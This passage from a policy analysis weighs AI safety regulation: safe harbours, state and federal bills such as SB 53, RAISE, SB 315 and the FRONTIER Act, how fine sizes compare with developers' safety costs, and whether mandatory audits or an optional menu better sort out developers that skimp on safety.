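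Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations could act as certifiers, and counted itself among them. It therefore had an interest in the scheme, though its estimate is consistent with others about the shortage of auditors. With so few certifiers, they might not compete enough to drive standards down, but the attorney general would also find it hard to shut down a bad one.

Replacing the near-complete defence with a presumption of due care made it easier to sort diligent developers from those that skimp on safety. Suppose, as in the earlier safe harbour example, that a full shield is worth 30 to a diligent developer and 70 to a skimping one. Suppose also that victims find enough evidence to overturn the presumption in 10% of cases against the diligent developer and 60% of cases against the skimping one. The presumption is then worth 27 to the diligent developer and 28 to the skimping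 one. An expected penalty of 28 is therefore enough to make certification unattractive to the skimping developer, compared with 70 under the full shield.

This depends on victims being able to see the evidence. If a developer can keep its internal records out of court, the presumption protects it almost as well as the full shield did. The regulator could require certified developers to preserve records of their safety decisions and hand them over after an incident.

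The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their models at work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about its model's design, abilities and limits. Lummis's office argues that outdated liability rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals are using the tools, according to NBC News.

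The information might help those professionals avoid mistakes, but it would do little to separate developers by their safety effort. If the documents cost either developer 1 to write and the protection is worth 10, both will publish them and gain 9, just as both would donate to safety research in the earlier example.

### Rules that give developers no choice

Other American laws set the same requirements for every large developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a published safety framework and reports of serious incidents. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), it also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties for violations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims.

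New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and adds an annual independent audit from 2028. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the auditors get all the materials they reasonably need and report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how well its internal controls work. State officials can read the full report, and the developer has to publish a summary.

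In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would replace much of this with national rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents.
- A developer that also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must write and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
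- With revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, it must also hire a licensed verification body to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate.

The revenue and spending are measured over three years. A developer cannot pick its tier, except by shrinking, so the tiers are not a menu. They impose heavier duties where models are likely to be most dangerous, whereas a menu that sorts developers by cost does not. The summary mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that comply. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee in July 2026 and that it was still pending there.

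### Fines compared with the cost of safety

According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the state laws cap a developer's liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million. An earlier draft of the federal bill allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the FRONTIER Act keeps that figure. The table assumes that the regulator audits every developer every year, detects 80% of skimping and always imposes the maximum fine.

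| Rules | Largest fine | Expected penalty in $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | $1–3 million | 0.8–2.4 |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | 292 for one violation that lasts all year |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 240 for a developer with $10 billion in turnover |

In the running example, the high-cost developer saves 60 by skimping, and sorting developers with a reward of 30 requires an expected penalty of 30. The state fines are far too small to deter skimping or to sort developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty for a single violation lasting 75 days would be enough to deter the high-cost developer from skimping. The EU's fines could do the same for any developer with more than $2.5 billion in turnover. In practice, expected penalties would be lower, because regulators seldom audit everyone and courts seldom impose the maximum.

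The state laws may still deter skimping in other ways. A published audit that finds broken promises could drive customers away from a large developer, and whistleblowers can reveal problems between audits. The high-cost developer would comply under Illinois's law only if bad publicity would cost it about $72 million on top of a $3 million fine. A loss that large is plausible for a company with billions in revenue, but a regulator can't count on it.

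The larger weakness is that developers write their own frameworks under SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. A high-cost developer can promise little, keep its promises and pass its audit. In effect, it picks its own obligations from an unlimited range, with no extra reward for demanding ones. An ambitious promise can help a company's reputation, but breaking it can now bring a fine, so some diligent developers may promise less than they actually do.

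The FRONTIER Act would limit this by letting a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks. For the largest developers, verification bodies would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But two honest assessors could easily disagree on such a broad question, so careful developers might face more false alarms.

### Do mandatory audits make a menu unnecessary?

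If auditors examined every large developer thoroughly each year, the regulator would learn about safety effort directly, without paying a reward or interpreting developers' choices. Mandatory audits would also cover developers that find safety expensive, including those with the most dangerous models, and would slow all rivals together. Annual audits look affordable because there are only a few large developers.

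Some developers support this approach. According to the committee's analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill. The analysis also quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compares AI models to aeroplanes and argues that authorities should be able to block releases that fail high safety standards. He wants qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, evaluators could publish their disagreements with a company's risk report. Anthropic also suggests pooled or public funding so that evaluators do not depend on the companies they assess.

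The usual reply is that there are too few auditors. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, an independent observer, also sees a problem. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

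A mandate can work as well as a menu even when auditors are scarce. Suppose there are ten developers, half of them diligent, and enough auditors for three deep audits a year. Under a mandate, the auditors spread the same work over all ten, and their detection rate falls in proportion, from 80% to 24%. A developer caught skimping loses 150, so the expected penalty is 36. The five diligent developers comply, because skimping would save them only 20, while the high-cost ones skimp. The mandate secures effort from the same developers as the menu would, without paying any of them a reward.

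In this case, the menu gives the regulator more information. Under the mandate, all ten developers report that they comply, and the auditors catch about one of the five that don't, whereas under the menu those five openly take the standard track. Sorting requires an average of only 1.25 deep audits a year on the open track, so the auditors have time left to examine developers on the standard track. Whether the information is worth five rewards of 30 depends on how the regulator would use it.

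Shallow audits may also catch less skimping than this calculation assumes. If they caught only 5% of hidden skimping, the rate used earlier, even the diligent developers would gain by skimping under the mandate. A few deep audits of developers that chose the open track would then secure more effort than ten shallow ones. The case for a menu is therefore strongest where shallow audits miss most of what deep audits would find.

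A regulator could also add a menu to an existing mandate. If every large developer already undergoes a thorough annual audit, the same auditors could check, at little extra cost, whether developers on an open track did more than the law requires. But with fines capped at $3 million, annual audits can support a gap of at most 12, including the lost reward, and the diligent developer needs a gap of at least 20. Raising the cap to about $6 million would be enough to attract that developer and deter the high-cost one from skimping, even allowing for false alarms.

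The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on audits and transparency but leave their purchasing rules alone. A state could therefore still reward developers on an open track by favouring them when it buys AI systems, though this would attract only developers that want its business.
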